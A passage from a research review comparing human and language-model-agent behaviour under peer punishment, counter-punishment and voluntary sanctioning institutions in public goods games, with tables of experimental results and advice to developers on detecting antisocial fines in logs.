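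At first sight this is what Nikiforakis and Normann found in people, for whom fines worked only above a certain ratio. But much of the result follows from the set-up. The prompts told some agents to punish and told the free riders to give in once punished, and the model followed these instructions every time it ordered. A formula then decided who switched strategy. With the values used in the experiment, the probability of copying an agent that is d units ahead is

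1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

An agent that falls 3 units behind after a single fine therefore switches with a probability of about 95 percent. The experiment confirms that Llama 3 can carry out the strategies in a well-known theory of punishment. It doesn't test whether agents would choose to punish, or change their behavior after a fine, without being told to. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues also ran only one simulation for each of the six conditions and call their results preliminary.

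The runs with no stated penalty may be more useful in practice. In those runs, Llama 3 chose the amounts itself and seems to have set them too low to deter anyone. A developer who adds a sanction should therefore specify the penalty amounts in the rules.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model is the best-supported explanation. Vallinder and Hughes held the game, the prompts and the number of agents constant, and found an increase with one model and a large loss with another. In the fishing village, the model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time when fish were plentiful, but only 6 percent when they were scarce. The same punishment rule can evidently help one population and harm another, so a test on one model is a poor guide to how the rule will work with another.

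Fines only help if the population behaves differently afterwards. The experiments also differ, less visibly, in which part of the system produces that change.

| Study | How a fine can change later behaviour | Comparison with and without fines |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf | The agent must change its own decisions | Yes |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Poorer agents drop out, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies | Yes |
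| Gupta and colleagues | The agent must change its own decisions, with a shared policy and its neighbours' results in view | Only for rule-based agents |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | The prompt tells free riders to reform, and a formula spreads successful strategies | No |

Fines worked most reliably in the diner's dilemma, where the agents did not have to figure anything out for themselves. They were least effective in Bin Tareaf's experiment, where a group had ten rounds and no outside help. This pattern is consistent with agents being bad at learning from fines and needing some other process to do the learning for them, but this is only a plausible reading, because there are few studies and they all use different games.

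Selection across generations is one such process. In the standard donor game, the prompt shows an agent its own strategy and current resources but not its past encounters, so the agent could learn little from a fine. A fine could still make the agent less likely to survive, and newcomers therefore less likely to copy its strategy.

Selection did not help the Gemini agents, though, and in some populations it reduces cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs, in a game where six players must jointly reach a target. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because a member who contributes less always ends up with more than the others in its group. When the risk was high, groups chosen this way reached the target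 in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for groups chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. A developer who replaces the worst-performing agents should therefore compare them across many groups.

Improvement over generations is not always due to selection either. Newly created Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so cooperation might have grown even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and adds a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection. The donor game with punishment has no such control.

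The lessons agents inherit also matter. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different open-weight models play a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Some groups first played shorter games, and another model wrote strategic lessons from those games into their prompts. Groups that went through the full course averaged 153.6 tokens, against 211.7 for groups with no preparation. When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, earnings rose to 251.1. Defection was profitable in the early games, and the agents carried that conclusion into a game where cooperation could have been profitable. Vallinder and Hughes used a much better filter, passing on only the strategies of the richer half of agents.

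Madmoun and Lahlou also let some groups exchange one-word messages. Contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent of tokens, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5, so contributions alone can be a misleading measure of how well agents do, as they can for people. The researchers attribute the lower earnings to agents being exploited and punished after announcing that they were willing to cooperate. With a multiplier of 4.0 instead of 1.6, messages raised both contributions and earnings. All of these groups could punish, so we can't tell from this experiment whether messages make fines more worthwhile, as they do among people.

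We don't know whether the visibility of payoffs explains any of the difference, because none of these studies varied it while keeping the punishment rule the same. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs because a model shown a familiar payoff table might reproduce a strategy from its training data. That is a reasonable concern with the public goods game, which is one of the best-known games in economics.

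### Whether agents respond to incentives at all

A fine is supposed to work by making free riding less profitable, so it requires agents whose behaviour depends on profit. An October 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that language model agents behave this way. They tested one model from each of five developers: Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their game has no punishment stage, but it measures how agents respond when the stakes change.

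Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability stated in the prompt. The group does best on average by contributing nothing when this probability is below 50 percent, and by contributing exactly 120 units, or 20 each, when it is above 50 percent.

Four of the five models paid roughly 20 units per agent at every risk level from 10 to 100 percent. Four also paid when the risk was zero and payments could achieve nothing. A strong dislike of risk could explain the payments at low risk, but not those at zero risk. When the researchers asked the models separately which strategy would earn more, three mostly answered correctly but then played much as before.

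The agents responded more to their partners than to the level of risk. Huynh and colleagues placed single agents among five scripted partners who always paid the same amount. In four of the models, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in payments, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 percent. If this carries over to fines, raising the fine-to-fee ratio would have little effect, and what agents see others do would matter more, but nobody has tested this directly.

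The wording of the goal also changed how much agents paid. At zero risk and with neutral wording, Claude Haiku agents paid 18.0 units on average. When the prompt added that only their own final cash payoff mattered, they paid 0.3. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their own resources, which may be one reason fines could influence them. An operator who wants fines to deter agents might therefore have to give them a more selfish goal first, which could create the free riding that the fines are meant to prevent.

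### The missing test on frontier models

A search found no peer-punishment experiments on the frontier models of late 2026. Huynh and colleagues studied recent models, but chose ones that a company might run in large numbers, and no player in their game could punish. The experiments above that allowed punishment used older or much smaller models.

The behavior of the strongest current models is hard to predict. A model that calculates well might free ride more, leaving more free riding for fines to correct. It might also recognize that punishing someone in the last round brings no return, and leave the punishing to others. Or it might contribute from the start, as most of Bin Tareaf's agents did, and then the main question would be whether it can refrain from punishing when punishment is unnecessary.

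The most informative experiment would take models that free ride when nobody can punish them and run the same groups with and without fines. If fines raised net payoff in most of these models, Bin Tareaf's results would not show that peer punishment fails among agents. If fines lowered contributions in these models too, the lack of free riding in the existing tests would no longer explain those results well.

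## Guarding against punishment of cooperators and retaliation

Fines can lower contributions if they land on the members who contribute most. In the four-member game, every extra token a member contributes costs that member 0.6 tokens. Fines offset this cost only if members who contribute more receive fewer punishment points. Let s be the number of extra points a member receives from the whole group for each extra token contributed. With a fine-to-fee ratio r and a marginal return a, contributing pays when

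s < −(1 − a) / r

With 3-to-1 fines, the threshold for s is −0.2, meaning that a free rider who keeps all 20 tokens receives four more punishment points than a full contributor. At s = 0, members receive the same number of punishment points whatever they contribute, so even heavy punishment does not deter free riding. When s is above 0, members who contribute more are fined more, which discourages contributing.

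Punishment is antisocial when the target contributed as much as the punisher or more. Early experiments rarely found much of it, but most took place in Western Europe and the United States.

### One game in sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were of similar age and from middle-class backgrounds, and most did not know each other. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Members never learned who had fined them.

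In Boston, participants spent an average of 2.74 tokens to punish someone who had contributed 11 to 20 tokens less than they had. If three contributors each spend that much, a free rider loses about 25 tokens, twice what they gain by free riding. The cities differed only slightly in how hard people punished free riders (p = 0.059), but greatly in antisocial punishment, where people punish those who contributed as much as they did or more. In some cities, people punished these contributors as heavily as free riders.

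| City, from most to least antisocial punishment | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
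| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Punishment raised average contributions (out of 20 tokens) in 11 cities, though the increase was only weakly significant in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions under punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

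The same pattern appeared among groups within a city. Each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with an average contribution about 1.3 tokens lower in later rounds, while each extra point of punishment against free riders was associated with one about 0.5 tokens higher. These are correlations, but they suggest that one point of antisocial punishment can cancel the benefit of two or three points against free riders.

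Antisocial punishment also seems to make fines on free riders less effective. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions by less for each punishment point they received (rank correlation −0.87). Herrmann and colleagues suggest that low contributors have less reason to give more if they expect fines anyway, and that people in some places may feel less shame when others punish them.

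### Civic norms, the rule of law and revenge

Herrmann and colleagues used two measures of the surrounding society to explain the differences between cities. The first was civic norms, measured by how strongly a country's residents condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second was an index of the rule of law, which covers confidence in the police, the courts and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either measure was low. People also punished free riders harder where civic norms were strong.

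Antisocial punishment also varied with several other indicators, including individualism, and with only 16 cities it is hard to tell which feature of a society matters. In a commentary, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit that view well, because it scores poorly on democratic measures but has relatively little antisocial punishment.

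Revenge is the more direct explanation. Taking all the cities together, members who had been fined more in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities, weak in two and not significant in the other seven. Since nobody knew who had fined them, a free rider who wanted revenge had to guess, and the obvious guess was a high contributor.

Herrmann and colleagues also list motives for punishing cooperators that don't depend on having been fined earlier. Some people may want to earn more than everyone else, some may resent do-gooders who make them look bad, and some may punish anyone who departs from the group's usual behavior.

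### When the target can hit back

In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), group members learned after each round of fines who had fined them and could fine those people in return. In groups with fixed membership, targets retaliated against 30 percent of fines, usually with at least as many points as they had received. Contributions averaged 8.4 tokens, compared with 14.8 in three control groups whose members could not retaliate.

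Counter-punishment made fines rarer and less effective. Members sent fewer fines than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though they had more free riding to punish. Only about 30 percent of fined members contributed more in the next round, compared with 89 percent of fined low contributors in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. The published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), concludes that cooperation breaks down and that groups earn less than they would with no punishment.

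A second chance to punish isn't always harmful, because members can use it not only to retaliate but also to punish people who fine contributors or who leave the punishing to others. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated these uses by varying what members learned about the fines. They ran 20 rounds with 120 students in Rennes, with six groups of four in each version.

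| Stages of punishment per round | What members learned about earlier fines | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing about who sent them | 15.5 |
| Two | Who fined the others, but not who fined them | 16.2 |
| Two | Who fined whom | 10.6 |
| Two | Only who fined them | 7.2 |
| Five | Who fined whom | 9.9 |

Contributions were lowest when members could see only who had punished them, and average earnings were then about what a group earns if nobody contributes or punishes. Contributions recovered when members could not see who had punished them, although they still tried to guess and punished those who had fined others heavily. With five punishment stages, some groups fell into feuds. Members received an average of 4.1 punishment points per round, which cost them 41 percent of their earnings, and some seem to have saved their fines for the last stage, when nobody could retaliate.

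People seem to retaliate out of anger. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had teams of three students each play as a single member and analysed their chat logs. Emotion was the only motive that reliably predicted counter-punishment. Teams and individuals also retaliated about as strongly against members who had fined a low contributor as against those who had fined a high one. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger leads people both to punish and to retaliate, while guilt restrains retaliation.

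Strategy is an unlikely explanation for retaliation, because people also retaliate when they cannot gain from it. In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis, 2014), many participants retaliated against an outsider who had fined them, even though they would not meet again. The threat of retaliation made outsiders much less willing to punish. Agents who report offences to an authority face the same threat.

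### Antisocial punishment without anger

Antisocial punishment can also spread in a population without emotions. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) models players who contribute, free ride or stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff. Each of the 24 possible strategies combines one of these choices with a rule for which of the three types to punish. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

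Without punishment, the population cycled, with free riders displacing contributors, players who stayed out displacing free riders, and contributors displacing those who stayed out. Averaged over 100,000 random choices of the payoffs, 34 percent of the population contributed. That share rose to 87 percent when only contributors could punish, and they could punish only free riders. When everyone could punish anyone, it fell back to 34 percent, because punishment then protected whichever strategy was already common. For example, players who stayed out did well by fining contributors, who would otherwise have displaced them.

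These results depend largely on the option to stay out. In a version of the model without it, free riders who punish contributors were always the most common type, unlike in most human groups. The model is still relevant to developers who copy their highest-earning agents, because they are selecting by payoff. The gap between 87 and 34 percent also supports restricting who may fine whom.

### Agents that fined contributors

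Teo ran the game of Herrmann and colleagues with instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes as the agents, using 24 groups of four for each setting. Teo's targeting slope is the slope from a regression of the punishment an agent received on its contribution. If punishment is counted in points, this is the s defined above.

| Parameters (billions) | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 |
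|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Contributions were lower with punishment at every size. Teo compares this with a human gain of about 12 tokens, but average human contributions also fell slightly in Athens and Riyadh, so the agents are close to the bottom of the human range.

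At three model sizes, the fines were clearly antisocial. With a slope of 0.62, an agent that contributes ten tokens more than another receives about six more punishment points and loses 18 tokens as a result. The largest model instead fined low contributors more heavily. Its slope was −0.25, slightly beyond the −0.2 at which contributing becomes profitable.

Poorly targeted punishment doesn't explain the pattern of falling contributions. Contributions fell most at 3 billion parameters, where high and low contributors received about the same punishment. They also fell slightly at 32 billion, where the fines should have made contributing worthwhile. These results are consistent with agents that barely adjust during a run, as Teo found in the game without punishment. If agents adjust that little, better targeting alone would not make the institution work.

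Teo argues that the antisocial fines were not revenge. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the slope was already above 1 in the first round, before anyone had been fined. This is good evidence for those two sizes, but at 7 billion the first-round slope was −0.54, so the agents started by fining low contributors and later switched to high contributors.

The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next was also close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12. This is only weak evidence that agents don't retaliate, because they did not know they had been fined. The punishment prompt included the current contributions and the price of a point, but not the fines the agent had received. Human participants knew they had been fined, though not by whom.

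Teo also tested four names for the same sanction (punishment, deduction, fee and points) at four model sizes. Contributions were lower than without the sanction in 15 of the 16 combinations. No name was consistently better or worse, but the size of the effect varied a lot. At 14 billion parameters, agents contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt used "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the reported range of 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, which comes from the "deduction" wording.

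Teo treats the targeting slopes as a secondary observation that needs replication, because they changed sign between sizes and varied substantially with the wording. The program also recorded any answer it could not read as zero punishment. If these failures were random, they would shrink a slope without changing its sign. All the agents come from one older family of models.

### Why agents might fine a contributor

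Low contributions and fines on contributors can thus come from revenge in people but from something else in agents. This matters because several remedies for people work against revenge. Hiding the punisher's name restored cooperation in Rennes, but Teo had already told agents in the prompt that targets would not know who had punished them, and agents at three sizes still fined contributors.

Little is known about what leads language model agents to punish. The most detailed study, *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,017 people with 1,017 agents on each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Participants watched one player split 30 points with another, and could then give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Before deciding, participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were.

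All four models punished more often than people and gave less weight to what it cost them. People punished more as the split became more unequal, while the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues left out the emotion ratings, and both people and models punished less. They take this as evidence that emotion-like states in the models cause punishment, but a question about feelings might also draw the model's attention to the unfairness. Either way, an operator can change how much agents punish by adding or removing one question.

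The study did not test retaliation, and nobody in it could punish a generous player, but it suggests that some models follow a rule close to "punish any departure from equality". In a public goods game, the same rule could lead an agent to fine anyone who stands out, including the highest contributor. Another possible explanation is that small models copy numbers from the prompt. Teo's prompt listed each member's contribution and then asked for a number for each member, so an agent that copied the contributions would seem to punish generosity. If copying is the cause, listing what each member kept instead would reverse the pattern.

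### Checking the log

A developer can find most of these problems in an ordinary log of contributions and fines:

- Compute s by comparing members of the same group in the same round. A slope pooled across groups can be positive merely because groups that contribute more also punish more. Fines that deter should give a value below −(1 − a)/r.
- Plot the points received against the gap between the target's contribution and the punisher's. Agents that fine everyone who stands out produce a V shape, which a single slope can hide.
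- Look at the first round separately, because antisocial punishment there cannot be revenge.
- To test for retaliation, use copied runs again, this time showing the fine to the target in one copy and hiding it in the other. If the target punishes more when it can see the fine, it is probably retaliating.
- Record unreadable answers separately from decisions not to punish.

Herrmann and colleagues have published their data, so a developer can compute the same measures for people.

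Teo tested one remedy on agents, renaming the sanction, and it gave no consistent improvement. Human groups have had more success with a second stage of punishment. In the experiments by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, members could fine others based on their punishment records, without knowing who had fined them personally. They fined those who had punished high contributors the most, and both contributions and earnings rose. A second stage could backfire among agents that all run on the same model, because the agents judging the punishers would probably share the punishers' bias.

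If retaliation is the problem, the operator can keep punishers' names in its own log and leave them out of the agents' prompts. If agents fine contributors for other reasons, the software could reject any fine against a member who contributed at least as much as the punisher. This rule doesn't depend on the agents' motives, and Rand and Nowak's model gives some reason to expect it to help, but it needs an accurate record of contributions. A developer could test the rule by running the same population with and without it. If contributions stayed low even though every remaining fine fell on someone who had contributed less than the punisher, then misdirected fines were not the main problem. Results from Teo's largest model suggest that this could well happen.

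## Letting agents choose between groups with and without sanctions

In most experiments so far, the researchers decided whether members could punish each other. An operator can also run one group with sanctions and one without, and let each member choose between them. The risk is that free riders will choose the group where nobody can fine them. People did this at first, but most later moved to the group with sanctions.

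### How people came round to sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Science* in 2006. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, presents it again together with several follow-ups. The 84 participants formed seven populations of 12 and played 30 rounds, each with three stages:

1. Everyone chose the sanctioning group or the sanction-free group for that round.
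2. Everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in their own group's pot. The multiplier was 1.6, whatever the size of the group.
3. Everyone received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend them on each other. The fine-to-fee ratio was 3 to 1, and a reward point cost one token and gave one. Members of the sanction-free group just kept theirs.

After each round, all participants saw what everyone in both groups had contributed and earned, without names. Each member earns 52 tokens per round if everyone cooperates fully and there are no fines, and 40 if nobody contributes.

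Only 37 percent of participants chose the sanctioning group in the first round. They contributed more than the others, 12.7 tokens against 7.3, but spent so much on fines that they earned less, 38.1 tokens against 44.4. Participants who contributed five tokens or fewer earned 30.2 in the sanctioning group and 49.7 outside it. Based on these earnings, free riding outside the sanctioning group appeared to pay best, and more participants did it in the second round.

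From round 5 on, however, a high contributor in the sanctioning group earned more than a free rider outside it. As free riders filled the sanction-free group, contributions there collapsed and left little to exploit. In the sanctioning group, a small core kept contributing and fining. About 13 percent of participants both contributed at least 15 tokens and punished in the first round, which is one or two people in a population of 12. By the last round, 92.9 percent of participants had joined the sanctioning group and contributed 19.4 tokens on average, while those outside contributed nothing. Over all 30 rounds, contributions averaged 18.3 tokens inside the group and 2.9 outside.

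Part of that gap could reflect who joined, since the first members were already more generous, but the same people also behaved differently in the two groups. When participants moved into the sanctioning group, 80 percent of them raised their contribution, and 27 percent went from nothing to all 20 tokens. About 71 percent of those who moved out cut theirs.

Earnings can explain why people moved to the group with sanctions, but not why they started punishing there. A newcomer would have earned the most by contributing and leaving the punishing to others (second-order free riding), yet 63 percent began to punish as soon as they had switched. Gürerk and his co-authors attribute this to conformity, meaning that newcomers did what members of the group usually did. Conforming also cost little towards the end, when high contributors who punished earned under two percent less than those who didn't.

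Punishment stayed cheap partly because many members shared its cost. In a sanctioning group of eleven, the marginal return is about 0.15 and a free rider gains about 17 tokens, so six punishment points are needed to make free riding unprofitable. A lone punisher would recover only about half the cost of those points from one round of better behaviour, but ten punishers sharing the cost would pay less than one token each. The earlier calculation that large groups are harder to police therefore applies mainly where few members are willing to punish.

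In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European labs. In five labs, the results met all the criteria they had registered in advance: by the last round, most people had joined the sanctioning group, and they contributed and earned more than those outside it. In Oxford only 64 percent joined, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings could have been due to chance. The study did not include any of the cities where Herrmann and colleagues had found heavy antisocial punishment, so the result may not hold in those cities.

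The initial reluctance to join the sanctioning group mostly did not replicate. Between 53 and 69 percent of participants chose it in the first round, although its members again earned less at first in every lab. Joining also did not guarantee cooperation. In the last round in Valencia, 92 percent of participants were in the sanctioning group, but they contributed only 10.7 tokens on average.

### Punishment or reward

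Members of the sanctioning group in the 2006 study bought 1.66 punishment points for every reward point they bought. Each punishment point was associated with a rise of about 0.44 tokens in the target's next contribution. Reward points had no reliable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative.

A follow-up by Gürerk and the same co-authors tested punishment and reward separately. In eight populations, members of the sanctioning group could only punish, and in six they could only reward. Each reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver.

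| Alternative to the sanction-free group | Joined it in round 1 | Its average contribution, round 1 | Its average contribution, round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 31% | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| Reward only | 76% | 7.9 | 7.0 |

People liked the reward group better but did worse in it. The punishment group eventually attracted more than 90 percent of participants, while the reward group stayed about the same size. The researchers' theoretical analysis was badly wrong about the punishment group. It used a standard model of people who dislike unequal earnings, which predicted that contributions would most likely fail in both groups under either arrangement.

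### Seven agents and fifteen rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language model agents play the 2006 game in groups of seven, with every agent in a group running on the same model. Each group played 15 rounds with the same multiplier and prices as in the human experiment. Each agent saw its own recent history and anonymous data on the others, and had to give a reason for every decision.

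| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishment points per reward point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.62% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.52% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.00% | 0.60 |

The first row makes people look better relative to the agents than they should, because the 18.3 tokens are the average for members of the sanctioning group only and the 92.9 percent is for the last round only, while the figures for agents cover every agent in every round. The punishment-only follow-up allows a fairer comparison. Its participants, inside and outside the sanctioning group, contributed an average of 10.9 tokens over the first 15 rounds. By that standard, Llama did far better than people, o3-mini at medium effort did about as well, and only o1-mini did much worse. The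 comparison is still rough, since the follow-up's populations were larger and had no rewards.

The human finding is about how behavior develops over time, and Llama and GPT-4o agents ended up in the sanctioning group, as people did, without going through the same process. Llama agents chose the sanction-free group only twice in 525 choices (seven agents over 15 rounds in each of five runs). They never saw that group collapse and had nobody outside their own group to compare themselves with. The first agents to join the sanctioning group gave sensible reasons, such as encouraging cooperation and deterring free riders, but had not learned them from experience. Most of Bin Tareaf's models also developed differently from people, although they started out much as people do.

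There is also no run in which these agents had only the sanction-free group, so Llama's agents might have contributed 18 tokens there too. In single runs with altered prices, they contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment point took only one token from the target and 18.5 when each point cost the punisher three. Among people, contributions decay when fines are that weak. Something other than the threat of fines seems to have kept Llama's contributions up.

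### Who received the extra 20 tokens

The second 20 tokens could distort the choice of group. In the human experiments everyone received them, because otherwise, Gürerk explains, people might join the sanctioning group just for the extra money. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the tokens as a budget for members of the sanctioning group. They also tested a version of the prompt that presents the game as a community project. In that version, agents read that those who join will receive the tokens, with no mention of anyone else.

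If outsiders got nothing, joining would be worth 20 tokens a round, more than the 12 that full cooperation adds. A joining rate near 100 percent would then show little more than that the agents can work out which option earns more tokens.

The reported earnings contradict this description of the payments. With an average contribution of 5.39 tokens, o1-mini agents earned an average of 20 + 0.6 × 5.39 = 23.2 tokens before the sanctioning stage. If only the 28 percent who joined had received a budget, average earnings could not have exceeded 28.8 tokens. The reported average was 39.83, so the program must have paid outsiders as well. One o1-preview agent noticed these payments in the data, writing that agents outside who contributed nothing received 40 tokens.

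An agent that reads a promise of 20 tokens for joiners, and nothing about outsiders, has good reason to expect that it will forfeit the 20 tokens by staying out. It can learn otherwise only from the record of an agent that stayed out, and the Llama runs hardly ever produced one. The o1-mini agents did leave, and found that they kept the tokens. Wherever the prompt had this gap, it would have inflated the joining rate most in the models that joined most. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that both groups receive the tokens would remove the ambiguity.

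### Agents that reward

All nine model settings in the study assigned more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see this as a different way of enforcing cooperation and doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

The ratio partly reflects how much there was to punish. None of the four traditional models (those not trained for long reasoning) ever contributed five tokens or fewer. The human ratio includes the early rounds, when 16 percent of the sanctioning group's members were free riding. The models that did free ride mostly did so outside the sanctioning group, where no one could fine them. To measure a preference properly, researchers would have to show agents the same contributions that people saw and compare the sanctions that agents and people buy.

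Agents can also punish a good deal even when their ratio of punishment to reward is low. Rewards at one to one only move tokens between members, so average earnings should be 40 + 0.6 × (average contribution), minus four tokens for every punishment point. Before subtracting punishment, the formula gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, which almost never punished, close to the reported 48.07. For Llama it gives 51.2, but the reported figure is 46.83. If punishment explains the whole difference, each Llama agent assigned about one punishment point per round and, at a ratio of 0.06, about 18 reward points, nearly its entire budget. GPT-4o earned more than Llama while contributing five tokens less. GPT-4o-mini, another traditional model, contributed 14.9 tokens and earned only 41.4, barely more than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

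Rewards could offset the gain from free riding, but only if they depend on contributions. Free riding gains an agent 15.4 tokens in a group of seven, so a full contributor would have to receive at least 15.4 more reward points than a free rider, or 2.6 from each of the other six members. Each agent has 20 tokens to spend, which is enough. But if everyone rewards everyone equally, each member gets back what it gave and free riding is as profitable as before. A Llama agent wrote that it would "reward all agents equally" in a round when all had contributed everything. No free rider ever appeared, so we don't know whether the agent would have rewarded one.

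This makes Llama's cooperation hard for an operator to rely on. The results for people in the reward group are discouraging, and these populations never included a member who took advantage of the others.

### Whether reasoning corrupts cooperation

*Corrupted by Reasoning* takes its title from its most widely repeated result, that all four traditional models contributed more on average than any of the five reasoning settings. Later papers state it more strongly. *PAVE* (2026), which proposes a design for agents that can break rules for legitimate reasons, summarises the result as showing that reasoning agents systematically choose the group without enforcement and exploit it.

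The summary describes o1-mini well. Its agents chose the sanction-free group 72 percent of the time, and 69 percent of their contributions were five tokens or fewer. The shares for o1-preview, from a single run, were 52 and 51 percent. The summary does not fit the third model, o3-mini.

| o3-mini setting | Runs | Average contribution | Contributed 5 or fewer | Chose the sanctioning group | Average earnings |
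|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 5 | 9.28 | 7% | 43% | 43.71 |
| Medium effort | 5 | 11.07 | 0% | 100% | 41.47 |
| High effort | 1 | 12.57 | 30% | 70% | 36.95 |

This is the only comparison in the study that varies reasoning effort within a single model. Contributions rise with effort, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. But earnings fall, and at high effort they drop below the 40 tokens that a group of pure free riders would earn. By the formula above, those agents destroyed more than ten tokens each per round through punishment. Excessive punishment is a problem for the operator, but a different one from free riding. There was only one run at high effort, so neither trend is well established.

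At medium effort, o3-mini's behavior is more habitual than cooperative. In the published example, all seven agents joined the sanctioning group and contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. No agent punished or rewarded another. Like the participants in Valencia, they joined without cooperating fully.

The gap between traditional and reasoning models is also hard to attribute to reasoning. The three reasoning models all came from OpenAI, whereas the traditional ones came from three developers. No model was tested both with and without reasoning training, so other differences in how OpenAI trained its models could explain the gap. The agents' stated reasons for choosing a group also overlap. GPT-4o classified these reasons and found payoff maximisation in 94 percent of those from the increasingly cooperative models and in the same share of those from o1-mini, though the cooperative models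 much more often added that they wanted to encourage others to cooperate. These justifications were written on request and may not show what produced the decisions.

One o1-mini agent's record suggests a more specific explanation. In the first round it joined the sanctioning group, contributed 10 tokens, half its endowment, and ended with −10.7. Since it had kept 10 tokens, received a budget of 20 and got something back from the pot, it must have lost at least 43 in the sanctioning stage, although its free riding had gained it less than 8. In the second round it left, contributed nothing and earned more. By the third round it was giving the fines as its reason for staying away.

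That is a reasonable response to those numbers, and many people did the same in the second round of the 2006 experiment. But some people stayed in the sanctioning group and kept contributing, which made it worth rejoining. If every agent runs on the same model and draws the same conclusion from an expensive first round, none will stay. This is one agent's history and may not be typical, but it shows how excessive fines can empty a group that members are free to leave.

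The result is decent evidence that o1-mini free rides in this game, but weak evidence that reasoning makes agents free ride in general. In single runs with other multipliers, prices and wordings, o1-mini still free rode in 46 to 91 percent of decisions. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier. The newer models in the study by Huynh and colleagues mostly did not free ride, though that study's game offered no choice of group.

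A search found no reruns of the group-choice game on models from 2026. The closest study is *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which builds on the 2006 experiment but adds managers and elections, so it belongs with the question of voting on rules.

### Whether joining transfers

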